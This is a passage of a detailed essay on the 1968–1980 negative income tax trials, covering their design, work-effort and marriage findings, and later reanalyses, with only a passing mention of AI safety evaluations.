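# When flawed social experiments steer policy: the negative income tax trials and their lessons for AI safety evaluations

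## The negative income tax and the experiments that tested it

A negative income tax (NIT) pays a family a guaranteed sum and withdraws part of it for each dollar the family earns. Between 1968 and 1980, the United States government ran four randomized trials that paid an NIT to several thousand low-income families and compared them with similar families outside the programme. Canada ran a fifth trial in the province of Manitoba. In *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the economist Alicia Munnell describes the earliest trial, in New Jersey, as the first large-scale attempt to test a policy by assigning people to alternative programmes at random.

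The officials who planned the trials mainly wanted to know how much less people would work, but the most influential finding was about marriage. Interim results from Seattle and Denver suggested that guaranteed income broke up couples. These results became a public controversy in 1978, while Congress was considering a welfare bill. Years later, Cain and Wissoker reanalysed the data and cast serious doubt on the finding.

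The question also applies to AI safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or how well its safeguards work. Developers and governments use these tests when deciding whether to release a system and what rules to impose, so a mistaken result can shape a decision before another team has had time to repeat the test.

### How a negative income tax works

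Two numbers define an NIT plan. The guarantee is the payment to a family with no other income. The tax rate is the share of each dollar earned that the programme subtracts from that payment. Moffitt (2003) writes the rule as B = G − tY, where B is the benefit, G the guarantee, t the tax rate and Y the family's own income.

With a guarantee of $3,200 a year and a tax rate of 67 percent, a family with no earnings receives the full $3,200. If the family earns $1,500, the programme withdraws $1,005 and pays the remaining $2,195, for a total income of $3,695. At earnings of $3,000, the payment falls to $1,190 and total income rises to $4,190. The second $1,500 of wages leaves the family only $495 better off. Payments stop at the break-even income, which is the guarantee divided by the tax rate ($3,200 ÷ 0.67, or $4,776).

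Economists had two reasons to expect that people on such a plan would work less. The guarantee lets a family get by while earning less, and the tax rate reduces what each hour of work adds to its income, here to a third of the usual amount. Lowering the rate softens the second effect but raises the break-even income. At a 50 percent rate, the break-even income is $6,400. A family earning $5,000, which would have received nothing under the 67 percent plan, now collects $700 and so also has a reason to work less. Milton Friedman, who set out the idea in his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, later suggested a $3,600 guarantee for a family of four with a 50 percent rate. Moffitt calculates that payments under that plan would stop at an income of $7,200.

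The existing welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), went mainly to single parents. Some states also covered families with an unemployed father, but according to an official 1971 pamphlet, reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1972), families headed by a man generally could not get benefits in 26 states, however poor they were. In those states, a couple with two children and $3,000 in wages got nothing from AFDC while they lived together, though the mother and children might qualify if the father left. The NIT plan above would pay the family $1,190 without requiring him to leave. Many advocates therefore hoped that an NIT would help keep families together, which is partly why the Seattle-Denver result was such a surprise.

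### Why the government ran experiments

In October 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal agency that coordinated antipoverty programmes, proposed a national guaranteed income at an estimated cost of $4.7 billion. President Johnson did not send the plan to Congress. *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, names as obstacles the rising cost of the Vietnam War and the fear that a guaranteed income would cause many people to stop working.

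Nobody knew whether the fear was justified. Welfare programmes did not cover most able-bodied men, so their records did not show how such men would behave if the government offered them an income. Surveys could show that men with higher wages worked more hours, but those men may also have liked working more. Economists agreed that people would work somewhat less, but they could not say how much less, and the cost of a national programme depended on this.

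OEO already advocated a negative income tax when it began planning a trial in June 1966. According to GAO, the agency was convinced that its plan would pass if data showed that the feared drop in work would not happen. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) quotes a history with a similar account, in which OEO failed to persuade the President and then paid for a project to produce "hard evidence" that the plan was feasible. OEO's stake in the answer is a reason to treat the results with care, though random assignment limits how much a sponsor's preferences can bias them.

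### The five trials

The table's figures for the American trials come from GAO and from a survey by the economist Gary Burtless in a conference volume of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Details of the Manitoba sample and plans come from Widerquist, in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*. American guarantees are expressed as percentages of the official poverty line.

| Trial | Dates | Places | Families | Guarantees | Tax rates |
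|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1968–72 | Trenton, Paterson, Passaic and Jersey City, New Jersey; Scranton, Pennsylvania | 1,357 | 50 to 125% | 30, 50 and 70% |
| Rural | 1969–73 | One county in North Carolina, two in Iowa | 809 | 50 to 100% | 30, 50 and 70% |
| Gary | 1971–74 | Gary, Indiana | 1,799 | 77 and 101% | 40 and 60% |
| Seattle-Denver | 1970–78 (a small group to 1980) | Seattle, Washington; Denver, Colorado | about 4,800 | about 90 to 135% | 50 and 70%; also 70 and 80%, falling as income rose |
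| Mincome | 1974–78 | Winnipeg, Dauphin and other rural sites, Manitoba | 1,300 | C$3,800 to C$5,800 a year | 35, 50 and 75% |

The American trials had cost about $110 million by September 1980, roughly $76 million of it in Seattle and Denver. About $31 million went to families as payments, and the rest went to administration, data collection and research. Of some 8,750 families, a little over 4,900 had a guaranteed income. GAO judged the expense reasonable compared with the programmes at stake, which included President Carter's 1977 welfare proposal, estimated to cost $31.1 billion gross.

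The trials differed in which families they enrolled, what they offered and how long the plans lasted. New Jersey enrolled only two-parent families with a man of working age. Every family in the Gary trial was Black, and single mothers headed 59 percent of them. Seattle-Denver enrolled both family types and three ethnic groups, and it added a second treatment consisting of job counselling and subsidized training. Some of its families received only cash, some only the second treatment, some both, and a control group neither. Most families in the American trials were on a plan for three years, but about a quarter of those in Seattle-Denver had five, and researchers later moved a small group to a plan that was supposed to last twenty.

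Outside events disrupted several of the trials. Planners chose New Jersey partly because it gave no AFDC to families with an unemployed father, which would have allowed a clean comparison between the NIT and no benefit. In January 1969, five months after the first families enrolled, the state introduced that benefit on generous terms. Seattle had low unemployment when the federal welfare department negotiated its trial in 1969. By 1971 the rate was more than twice the national average, so the department added Denver to observe families in a city where jobs were plentiful as well. In Manitoba, the budget was fixed in dollars at a time of high inflation, and the governments that had started Mincome were replaced by others with different priorities, which closed it without funding the analysis. Much of the data stayed on paper for decades. Only part of Mincome was a randomized trial, because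 every low-income family in the town of Dauphin could join, leaving no control group there.

Other limits came from the planners' choices. No trial required anyone to look for work, although most of the major reform plans of the 1970s did. In New Jersey and the rural sites, OEO admitted only families with expected incomes up to 150 percent of the poverty line, which excluded most couples with two earners, who might have cut their hours to qualify. Participants also knew that the payments would end. A man who feared for his job after the third year might keep working even if he would have stopped under a permanent guarantee, while another might take time off because the payments were temporary. The first response would make a trial understate how much a permanent program reduces work, and the second would make it overstate the reduction. It is hard to say which error is larger.

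### How to read a randomized trial

In a trial with random assignment, chance decides who receives the treatment. In the rural trial, 374 families were assigned to an NIT plan and 435 to a control group that received no payments. The control group's behavior gave an estimate of what the other families would have done without the plan. If a local factory closes, families in both groups lose work, so the comparison between them is still fair. In a before-and-after comparison, the lost jobs would look like an effect of the payments.

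An intention-to-treat estimate compares all the families offered a plan with all the families in the control group, whatever they did next. In most of the trials, families had to choose each month between welfare and the NIT. A family that chose welfare still counts in the treatment group, because families that accept an offer may differ from those that decline it, and dropping those that decline would undo the randomization.

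Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can undo it too. Suppose that men who find better jobs stop answering the interviewers once their payments run out. The men who remain in the treatment group will then seem to work less than the controls even if the plan had no effect on anyone. The New Jersey experiment lost 269 of its 1,357 families to attrition. Its researchers also excluded 254 families that broke up during the trial and 141 that joined after it began, leaving 693 for the main results. Excluding families that broke up was the sort of decision researchers commonly made at the time, but it was doubtful because random assignment had made the original groups alike and nothing ensured that the couples who stayed together in each group were too.

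A balance test checks whether the treatment and control groups were similar before treatment began. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) ran such tests on two-parent families, half a century after the experiments. They found no sign that the original researchers had reported any. Seattle and Gary failed, while New Jersey, Denver and Winnipeg passed. In Seattle, men in the treatment group were earning less than the controls before the first payment. Random assignment can produce small differences by chance, but large ones suggest that something went wrong with the assignment.

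A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A two-hour gap in the average working week between two groups of 50 families could easily be an accident, but the same gap between two groups of 2,400 almost certainly would not be. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter. Small trials can also miss real effects, so a non-significant result from one does not establish that there was no effect.

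### Why poorer families got less generous plans

The designers first sorted families by their normal income before the trial, and in some places by race, family type or the length of the plan. They then drew lots within each group, with odds that differed from group to group. Researchers call this method the Conlisk-Watts assignment model, after the economists John Conlisk and Harold Watts. All four American trials and Mincome used a version of it.

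The designers placed more of the poorest families on low guarantees and more of the better-off families on high ones so that they could enrol more families for the same budget. New Jersey's most generous guarantee began at $4,125 a year for a family of four. At a 50 percent tax rate, a family on that guarantee would cost the trial the full $4,125 if it earned nothing, but $2,125 if it earned $4,000.

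The saving made the data harder to use. Suppose that 100 poorer families average 20 hours of paid work a week, that 100 better-off families average 40, and that the plan changes nobody's behaviour. The designers put 20 of the poorer families and 80 of the better-off on the plan and leave the rest as controls. The treatment group then averages 36 hours and the control group 24, so a researcher who compares them will conclude that a guaranteed income makes people work 12 hours more a week. Comparing families within each income group gives the correct difference of zero. Every sound analysis of these trials therefore has to compare treated families with controls in the same income group, and then average the results across groups.

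In practice researchers did this with an equation. Burtless, in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston volume, gives the general form:

Y = α + βT + γZ + δX + e

Here Y is the outcome, such as hours of work, and T is 1 for a family on any plan and 0 for a control. Z stands for the characteristics the designers used to sort families, X for other traits such as age and schooling, α for a constant, and e for everything the other terms don't explain. The main quantity of interest is β, the average effect of being on a plan, but the estimate can be trusted only if Z describes the sorting correctly.

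*Experimental Design, the Conlisk-Watts Assignment Model, and the Proper Estimation* (1980) had already noted that family characteristics and treatments were not independent in the Seattle-Denver data. Even so, as Riddell and Riddell point out, early studies often corrected for income and race separately. The lotteries, however, took place within combinations of the two. Separate corrections are enough only if the odds of getting a plan, or the families' usual behaviour, follow the same simple pattern across every combination, and the designers had no reason to ensure this.

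It is less clear how much this damaged the results. A report from the Stanford Research Institute, which ran the research in Seattle and Denver, concluded that assignment without regard to income might have changed the measured response to particular plans considerably, but probably not the overall result. Comparing households within groups also leaves few households in each group. Two-parent families in Denver were split into five income levels, three ethnic groups and, leaving aside the twenty-year plan, two durations. The 1,503 households that Riddell and Riddell could use were therefore spread over 30 combinations, or about 50 in each. Those 50 were divided again between treatment and control and among the various guarantees and tax rates.

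## New Jersey and after: what the experiments said about work

About a year after the New Jersey trial began, President Nixon asked Congress to guarantee an income to families with children. His Family Assistance Plan (FAP) of 1969, estimated to cost $5.5 billion, was the first guaranteed income any administration had proposed to Congress. Officials designed it before the trial had produced any findings. But opponents feared that recipients would stop working, and OEO was already paying researchers in New Jersey to find out whether they would.

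### The early release of 1970

*A Failure to Communicate* (Widerquist, 2002) reports that the researchers thought they were at least three years away from meaningful results. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts and colleagues) says the Nixon administration pressed the researchers to publish early to help its bill. Some members of Congress wanted the results too. In 1970 OEO released a preliminary report that found no evidence of significant reductions in work.

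OEO had little data to go on. The trial had enrolled families gradually, starting with 155 in the pilot city of Trenton in August 1968 and finishing with Scranton in October 1969. When *Adjusted and Extended Preliminary Results from the Urban Graduated Work Incentive Experiment* (Watts, 1970) updated the findings in June 1970, the first Trenton families had been in the trial for 22 months and the first Scranton families for eight. The researchers could not analyse a full year of data from every city until May 1971. Their first analyses were also crude. They sorted families by how much their earnings had changed and compared the treatment and control groups category by category.

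This method could easily miss a change in wives' work. According to Riddell and Riddell, New Jersey husbands averaged 439 hours of work in the quarter before payments began, and wives averaged 59. If every wife had halved her hours and no husband had changed his, the average couple's total hours would have fallen by only 6 percent, and its earnings by less if wives had lower wages than husbands. In a small sample, a difference that small is hard to tell apart from chance.

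GAO told the Senate that the findings were premature and inconclusive, as the researchers had warned before the release. In its 1981 report, GAO went further and wrote that later findings had disproved the early ones. That is too strong, at least for husbands. The federal welfare department's final report on New Jersey, published in December 1973, called the reductions in work "quite small", and husbands in the treatment group worked, on average, within two hours a week of those in the control group. *The New Jersey Graduated Work Incentive Experiment*, by Mathematica, the contractor that helped run the trial, also reports no widespread withdrawal from work. But white and Hispanic wives worked 31 and 55 percent less, respectively, than the controls. The 1970 conclusion therefore held up fairly well for men and badly for women, but OEO did not have the data to know either when it published.

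FAP passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. A revised version passed the House in 1971 and failed in the Senate in 1972. GAO attributes the defeats mainly to fear that able-bodied recipients would work less, although defeats in a three-year legislative fight probably had other causes too. The early release had addressed this fear but did not settle it. Russell Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, praised the welfare department for saying that careful experiments on work incentives should come before any guaranteed income. OEO had begun the New Jersey trial to win support for a plan, but Long treated the need for more trials as a reason to wait.

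### The estimates of 1981

By 1981 all four American trials had produced results on work. GAO reported the welfare department's estimates, based on those results, of how a plan with a guaranteed income near the poverty line and a 50 percent tax rate would affect working hours. Husbands would work 2 hours a week less than their usual 33.3, or 6 percent. Wives would work 2.5 hours less than their usual 12.5, or 20 percent, and single mothers 2.8 hours less than their usual 18.7, or 15 percent.

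GAO considered these estimates about as sound as anyone could expect. The trials were designed to measure work, they produced broadly similar results, and economists had predicted reductions of this kind. At a 1986 conference, economists reworked the data and, as Munnell reports, mostly got results similar to those already published.

The agreement was looser than this suggests. Moffitt, in *The negative income tax*, a survey of April 1981, listed the differences in weekly hours between treatment and control groups, with the size of each difference as a percentage of the control group's hours:

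| Trial and group | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, white | −1.9 (6%) | −1.4 (31%) | – |
| New Jersey, Black | +0.7 (2%) | +0.1 (2%) | – |
| New Jersey, Hispanic | −0.2 (1%) | −1.9 (55%) | – |
| Rural North Carolina, Black | −2.9 (8%) | −5.2 (31%) | – |
| Rural North Carolina, white | −2.1 (6%) | −2.2 (22%) | – |
| Rural Iowa, white | −0.5 (1%) | −1.2 (20%) | – |
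| Seattle-Denver, all groups | −1.8 (5%) | −2.1 (15%) | −2.6 (12%) |
| Gary, Black | −1.6 (5%) | +0.2 (4%) | −2.0 (28%) |

Moffitt found no clear pattern in the differences between racial groups and attributed them to random error. The Seattle-Denver experiment, with a sample large enough to compare the groups properly, showed no significant difference between them.

In the welfare department's figures, the reductions in work for husbands and wives differ by only 30 minutes a week, but the wives' reduction is more than three times as large in percentage terms. Most wives in the trials had no job and count as zero hours in the wives' 12.5-hour average, so a small change in hours becomes a large percentage. Hispanic wives in New Jersey had the largest percentage reduction in the table, at 55 percent, but the controls averaged only about three and a half hours a week. Moffitt suspected that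 this result was a statistical anomaly.

A percentage also depends on whose average a researcher divides by. Moffitt estimated that lowering the guarantee from 100 to 65 percent of the poverty line, as most bills before Congress proposed, would shrink the reduction in wives' hours by about 6 percentage points. He divided 1.7 hours by an average of 30 hours, which presumably covers only wives with jobs. Divided by 12.5 hours, the same change is 13 points. The number of hours matters more than either percentage for a programme's cost, because payments depend on how many dollars a family earns.

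The averages also don't show who cut back. If a hundred men usually work 40 hours each, an average reduction of two hours could mean that each man works two hours less, or that five of them have no job in a given week. According to Moffitt, men's response in the trials was mostly of the second kind. Few low-paid men could choose their hours, so the reduction came mainly from a small number who spent longer between jobs, while most men did not respond at all. The men's earnings did not rise during the trials, as they might have if longer searches had led to better-paid jobs. In New Jersey, some of the reduction came from less overtime.

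In Gary, the steel mills laid off thousands of men early in the trial. As jobs came back, employment rose faster among the controls than in the treatment group. Moffitt inferred that the payments had acted as a kind of unemployment insurance, letting men wait longer before they returned to work. But Riddell and Riddell's balance test showed that husbands in the treatment group were already about 6 percentage points more likely to have a job than the controls before the payments began. Employment may have risen faster among the controls simply because a larger share of them had started without jobs.

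By comparing families on different plans, researchers could also estimate how much each part of a plan mattered. Moffitt gives these averages for changes in weekly hours, in 1977 dollars:

| Change in the plan | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee $20 a week higher | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Tax rate 10 percent higher | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

Single mothers worked slightly more when the tax rate went up. The usual explanation is that a higher rate left them with less money, and that making up the loss mattered more to them than keeping less of each hour's pay. The estimates are midpoints of wide ranges, but families generally responded more to the guarantee than to the tax rate.

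### Earnings that families did not report

The researchers measured work largely from what families told them, and families on an NIT plan had a reason to underreport it. In Gary, each dollar of earnings a family reported cut its payment by 40 or 60 cents. Control families had no payment to lose. If mothers in both groups worked 20 hours a week but those on the plan reported only 17, a researcher comparing the reports would wrongly find that the plan had reduced work by 15 percent.

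There is good evidence that this happened in Gary. Single mothers in the treatment group under-reported their income substantially more than those in the control group, and Moffitt estimates that they actually reduced their work by about 9 percent, compared with the 28 percent in the original data. From an average of roughly seven hours a week, that is a drop of about 40 minutes instead of two hours. Under-reporting had no significant effect on the estimates for husbands. A study of Seattle and Denver, completed in 1980, found a similar problem in the original results there.

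The error made a guaranteed income look worse than it was. It matters most for the estimate that single mothers would work 15 percent less, because only Gary and Seattle-Denver enrolled enough single mothers to measure their response. In earlier work, Riddell and Riddell also concluded that random assignment had failed for single parents in Gary and Seattle. This leaves Denver as the only American site with a fair comparison for single parents. The true reduction was probably smaller than 15 percent.

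### Why both sides cited the same results

Widerquist counted at least 340 scholarly articles on the trials and found no consensus about what the trials meant for policy. In 1993 the economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson wrote in the *Journal of Labor Economics* that the trials had shown few adverse effects. In the same issue, Gary Anderson and Walter Block wondered why social scientists still supported a negative income tax after so many bad results. There was no agreed standard for how much of a reduction in work was too much.

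Supporters tended to point to the modest reductions in hours, and opponents to their effect on cost. A small cut in work can make a programme much more expensive, because the government replaces part of the lost earnings. With a $3,200 guarantee and a 67 percent tax rate, a family that earns $3,000 receives $1,190. If it cuts its earnings by 10 percent, to $2,700, its payment rises by 17 percent, to $1,391, and its total income falls by only $99.

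Estimates of this extra cost varied. GAO reports that in the welfare department's simulations, which used the Seattle-Denver results, reduced work could account for as much as 27 percent of the net cost of a national plan. That would add 37 percent to what the plan would otherwise cost. Levine and colleagues put the addition at about 25 percent for a guarantee near the poverty line. Widerquist cites Seattle-Denver researchers who put it above 50 percent, and a calculation by Burtless that taxpayers would in some cases have to spend $3 to raise recipients' incomes by $1.

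Newspapers often treated any reduction in work as proof that the negative income tax had failed. In 1977 United Press International reported that adults might stop looking for work, though none of the trials had found this. Columnists mocked the government for spending millions of dollars to learn that people work less when paid not to.

Widerquist holds the researchers partly responsible for this because they did not make clear what the trials had left out. The omission he stresses most is how employers would respond. A few thousand families are too few to change wages in a city, but under a national programme millions of people might offer fewer hours at the same time. Employers short of workers would then raise wages, which would bring back some of the lost hours.

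The standard model of supply and demand shows how much this could matter. Suppose that recipients would cut their hours by s percent if wages stayed the same. Let a be the percentage by which workers increase their hours when wages rise by 1 percent, and b the percentage by which employers reduce the hours they pay for. For small changes, the final result is:

fall in hours = s × b / (a + b)

If s is 6 and both a and b are 0.5, wages rise by 6 percent and hours fall by 3 percent. If employers refuse to pay more, b is very large and hours fall by the full 6 percent. If they need a fixed number of hours whatever the wage, b is zero and hours do not fall. The trials could measure s but not b. Widerquist therefore argues that their results set an upper limit on the national reduction in work and on the cost of a programme, and a lower limit on how much recipients would gain. Economists had known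 this since at least 1971. He found that a few had tried to simulate the final outcome, but none had presented the results as a range.

This limit holds only if the trials measured s correctly, but they may have underestimated it. Families in Seattle and Denver on five-year plans cut their work substantially more than those on three-year plans, which suggests that a permanent guarantee would have a larger effect. Moffitt cautions that much of the difference may have come from the unusually high guarantees in those cities. GAO notes that participants lived among neighbours who still expected them to work, and that a national programme might gradually weaken this expectation. On the other hand, the trials enrolled mainly low-income families, so a 6 percent reduction in their hours would be a much smaller share of all the work done in the country.

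### The re-estimate of 2025

Later reviewers described the effects on work as milder than GAO had in 1981. A 2018 survey concluded that the trials had reduced employment, but generally not by a statistically significant amount. In 2020 the World Bank wrote that only Seattle-Denver had produced consistently significant reductions. The most reassuring estimates came from Manitoba, where Hum and Simpson calculated in 1991 that men worked 17 fewer hours a year (1 percent) and women 15 fewer (3 percent). An article in *Vice* called Mincome "a staggering success", citing the percentages for men and married women.

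Riddell and Riddell argue that this consensus is wrong and rests on poor analysis of New Jersey and Manitoba. The original New Jersey researchers had kept only 693 of the 1,357 families. They had also discarded the first and last six months of data, reasoning that families were still getting used to the plan or were preparing for its end. Riddell and Riddell put back the families that had data and used all three years, which gave them a sample of 1,267 women and 1,208 men.

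For Manitoba, they first tried to reproduce Hum and Simpson's estimates, the only published ones from the randomized part of the trial, but could not. Hum and Simpson had reported 302 couples in the treatment group and 348 controls. The trial's records list 325 couples in the treatment group, 181 controls, and 195 couples whom the organizers had screened but never enrolled. If Hum and Simpson counted most of the unenrolled couples as controls, that would explain the extra controls. The mistake would be easy to make because the public data file records the unenrolled couples' hours as zero instead of missing. Those zeros would lower the control group's average hours and so hide a reduction in the treatment group's hours.

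This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 167 of the 348 controls had zero hours, the control average would have been about half its true level, and the plan would have seemed to make people work far more, but Hum and Simpson found a slight reduction. Something else in their method must have differed, and nobody can check what it was because their data and code are unavailable. They had also combined husbands with single, childless men, whom none of the American trials had studied, so their figure for men was not comparable with the American ones.

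Riddell and Riddell then went through the paper records at the Archives of Canada in Winnipeg. Across the whole trial, the files differed from the public data for fewer than 20 households. The archive also held records that no one had digitized, covering 95 couples whose household had changed during the trial, often through separation, and 220 couples from a group the organizers had added later to enlarge the sample. Adding these records raised the number of couples to 821, about 65 percent more than before.

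Their new estimates leave out Seattle and Gary, where the balance tests had failed. The percentages are intention-to-treat estimates:

| Site | Women's hours | Women's employment | Men's hours | Men's employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Scranton | −36% | −32% | −2% | no change |
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| Winnipeg | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |

All of these reductions are statistically significant except those for New Jersey men, though the one for Winnipeg men's employment is significant only at the 10 percent level. Riddell and Riddell stress that men in Scranton cut their hours by 9 percent, much like men in Denver and Winnipeg. That estimate comes from only 302 men, and its margin of error puts the reduction anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Men in Jersey City, Paterson and Passaic did not reduce their work.

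The change looks smaller in hours. The new estimates for women are reductions of 86 hours a year in New Jersey, 101 in Denver and 144 in Winnipeg, or between 1.7 and 2.8 hours a week. The welfare department's 1981 figure for wives was 2.5 hours a week. Men worked 2.4 hours a week less in Winnipeg and 3.3 less in Denver, compared with the department's figure of 2. Even in New Jersey, earlier surveys had put the reduction for wives at about 56 hours a year, or 25 percent. The sample was too small for that estimate to be statistically significant, and reviewers gradually came to treat it as a finding of no effect. Riddell and Riddell add evidence that New Jersey wives and Manitoba couples responded much as Denver couples did.

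The result for Winnipeg women is the most secure of the new findings because it does not depend on the newly digitized records. With the unenrolled couples removed, the old public file shows that women worked 145 fewer hours a year. It shows a reduction of 90 hours for men, which is not statistically significant, so the conclusion about Winnipeg men relies on the additional families in the digitized records.

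Other parts are still provisional. The work is a discussion paper, and its data and code were not yet available when it appeared in October 2025. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. The paper lists 579 Winnipeg couples in the treatment group and 274 controls, which makes 853, not 821. It gives the reduction for New Jersey men as 35 hours a year, but its quarterly estimate of 10.8 hours implies 43. The percentages for Denver and New Jersey also appear to be based on average hours before the trials, while those for Winnipeg appear to be based on the controls' hours during the trial, so they may not be strictly comparable. In New Jersey, the men who later dropped out had been working less than the others from the start, which could distort the finding of no effect. Families still reported their own hours, so hidden earnings could make the new reductions look too large, as they did for single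 mothers in Gary.

Even so, the re-estimate suggests that both advocates and opponents of a guaranteed income relied on weak evidence. Under-reporting in Gary exaggerated the effect on single mothers, which helped the opponents. The small New Jersey sample and the Manitoba figures made the effect on couples look minor or absent, which helped the advocates. The Manitoba figures kept circulating for more than thirty years, although no one else could reproduce them.

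## Seattle and Denver: did guaranteed income break up marriages?

Three sociologists, Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, studied marriage in the Seattle-Denver experiment using interviewers' records of when couples separated. In an interim result published in 1977, they found that couples with a guaranteed income broke up almost twice as often as control couples during the first two years. In their final report in 1983, they estimated the increase at 40 to 60 percent for white and Black couples. By then, opponents of welfare reform had been citing the finding for years.

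Later analyses of the data do not support an effect that large, but the experiment had too few couples to rule out a moderate one.

### How the original analysis worked

The researchers observed some couples for much longer than others, because the plans differed in length and some couples left the study early. A simple count of breakups would not have accounted for this, so they estimated the marital dissolution rate, which is the share of couples who separate or divorce per unit of time. If a group of couples is observed for a combined 400 years and 20 of them separate, the rate is 5 percent a year. A couple that leaves the study after 18 months without separating adds 1.5 years to the observation time and no breakups.

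To compare the groups, the researchers used an equation for the logarithm of the rate. In simplified form it is:

ln r = c + αE + βX

Here r is the dissolution rate, and E is 1 for a couple on an NIT plan and 0 for a control couple. X stands for other characteristics, such as income before the trial, years married, age and schooling, and c is a constant. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power α gives the ratio of the treatment group's rate to the control group's. For Black couples on five-year plans, α was 0.45, which gives a ratio of 1.57, so their dissolution rate was 57 percent higher than that of similar control couples. The researchers also assumed that each group's rate stayed constant during the trial, an assumption that was later disputed.

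The final report's main estimates cover the first three years. Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages*, give them as ratios:

| Length of plan | White couples | Black couples | Hispanic couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Three years | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.01 |

Only the five-year ratios for white and Black couples are statistically significant, but the effect they imply is large. About 16 percent of white control couples separated within three years, or roughly 5.6 percent a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.53 gives 8.6 percent a year, which means about 24 percent of white couples on a five-year plan would separate within three years.

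The researchers emphasized the five-year plans because they considered them more like a permanent programme. But 69 percent of the couples with a guaranteed income were on three-year plans, where the estimated increases were 16 percent or less. White and Black couples on five-year plans made up only a quarter of the couples with a guaranteed income. *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) reports an average ratio of 1.20 across all the plans and ethnic groups, which is an increase of 20 percent. That would still matter, but it is much smaller than the 40 to 60 percent that became famous.

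### The least generous plans had the largest effect

A guaranteed income can affect a marriage in two ways. Payments to the couple ease financial strain and give them something to lose by separating, which researchers call the income effect. Payments the wife could collect on her own make it easier for her to leave, which they call the independence effect.

The size of the independence effect should depend on how much more a wife would get from the NIT than from AFDC if she left. In both cities, AFDC guaranteed a mother with two children about $3,200 a year. The least generous NIT plans guaranteed $3,800 to a couple with two children, and $3,200 to the wife and children if the couple separated. These plans gave her no new financial reason to leave, and they gave the couple a reason to stay together. The most generous plans guaranteed $5,600 to the couple and $5,000 to the wife and children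 after a separation, which was $1,800 more than AFDC. Economists therefore expected the least generous plans to strengthen marriages, but they could not predict the effect of the most generous ones.

The original estimates contradicted this. Among couples on five-year plans, the $3,800 guarantee raised the dissolution rate by 82 percent for white couples, 60 percent for Black couples and 30 percent for Hispanic couples. The $5,600 guarantee raised it by only 14 percent for white couples and 20 percent for Black couples, and lowered it by 34 percent for Hispanic couples.

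Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, inferred that the NIT plans must have differed from existing welfare in ways other than money. In the final report they suggested that families on an NIT plan knew more about what a separated wife would receive, that she could get the money without a slow application, and that the payments carried less stigma than welfare. If a wife was too ashamed to claim AFDC but would accept an NIT payment, even a plan that paid no more than AFDC would make her more independent. A larger guarantee would also give the couple more to lose, which might explain why the generous plans did less harm. The economist John Bishop (1980), who accepted the finding, also suggested information, stigma and the burden of applying as possible explanations.

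Cain and Wissoker were not persuaded. They thought a mother determined to leave would find out about AFDC and apply for it. Ignorance and paperwork might delay a separation by a few weeks or months, but would rarely prevent one. They also noted that many families already on AFDC in Seattle and Denver had refused to switch to NIT plans that paid more, because they feared losing Medicaid or housing subsidies. This is only weak evidence against the stigma theory, since people already on welfare may have got used to the stigma, but nobody had direct evidence for the theory either.

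The assignment method probably explains little of the pattern. It put more of the poorest families on the low guarantees, so if poor couples separated more often, those guarantees would appear to cause more breakups than they did. But the original researchers adjusted for income, and *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) found only a weak and irregular relationship between income and breakups.

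### What Cain and Wissoker changed

Cain and Wissoker disagreed with the original divorce analysis about which couples and years to include, and about what to assume where data were missing. When they ran the original model on the original data, they got nearly the same results, including the same overall ratio of 1.20. They also praised the earlier work for its methods and thoroughness. Some popular accounts of basic income are therefore wrong to say that the divorce finding came from a single statistical error discovered years later.

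They first left out childless couples, about 10 percent of the sample, because only families with children could get AFDC. They also used every year of data instead of the first three, and weighted the three-year and five-year plans by the number of couples on each.

Cain and Wissoker's biggest change to the treatment groups was to separate cash from training. Of the 1,481 couples with a guaranteed income, 518 received only cash, while 963 could also get job counselling and subsidized training. The original researchers had included separate terms for training but assumed that cash had the same proportional effect whether or not couples were offered it. Cain and Wissoker objected that training could affect a marriage too. It might raise the husband's earnings and ease the couple's finances, or raise the wife's earnings and make her less dependent on him. Wives took part in the programme about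 as often as their husbands, although nearly two-thirds of the wives had been outside the labour force before the trial.

With these changes, Cain and Wissoker estimated a ratio of 1.14 for cash alone, 1.12 for training alone and 1.38 for the two together. Only the combined ratio is statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level.

These figures do not prove that the original assumption was wrong. If cash and training acted independently, the ratio for couples with both would be 1.14 × 1.12, or 1.28, and the gap between that and 1.38 is small compared with the margins of error. Separating the groups is a more direct way to estimate the effect of cash, but the estimate then rests on 518 couples instead of 1,481.

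Most of the difference between the famous result and the new one therefore appeared before Cain and Wissoker adjusted for missing data. The ratio falls from above 1.5 to 1.20 when the original estimates include all the plans and ethnic groups, and then to 1.14 with the new sample and the separate treatment groups.

### Couples who left the study

About 20 percent of control couples dropped out of the study, compared with 12 percent of couples on NIT plans. Cain and Wissoker argued that the couples who left differed in stability from those who stayed, and that this biased the results in opposite directions in the two groups.

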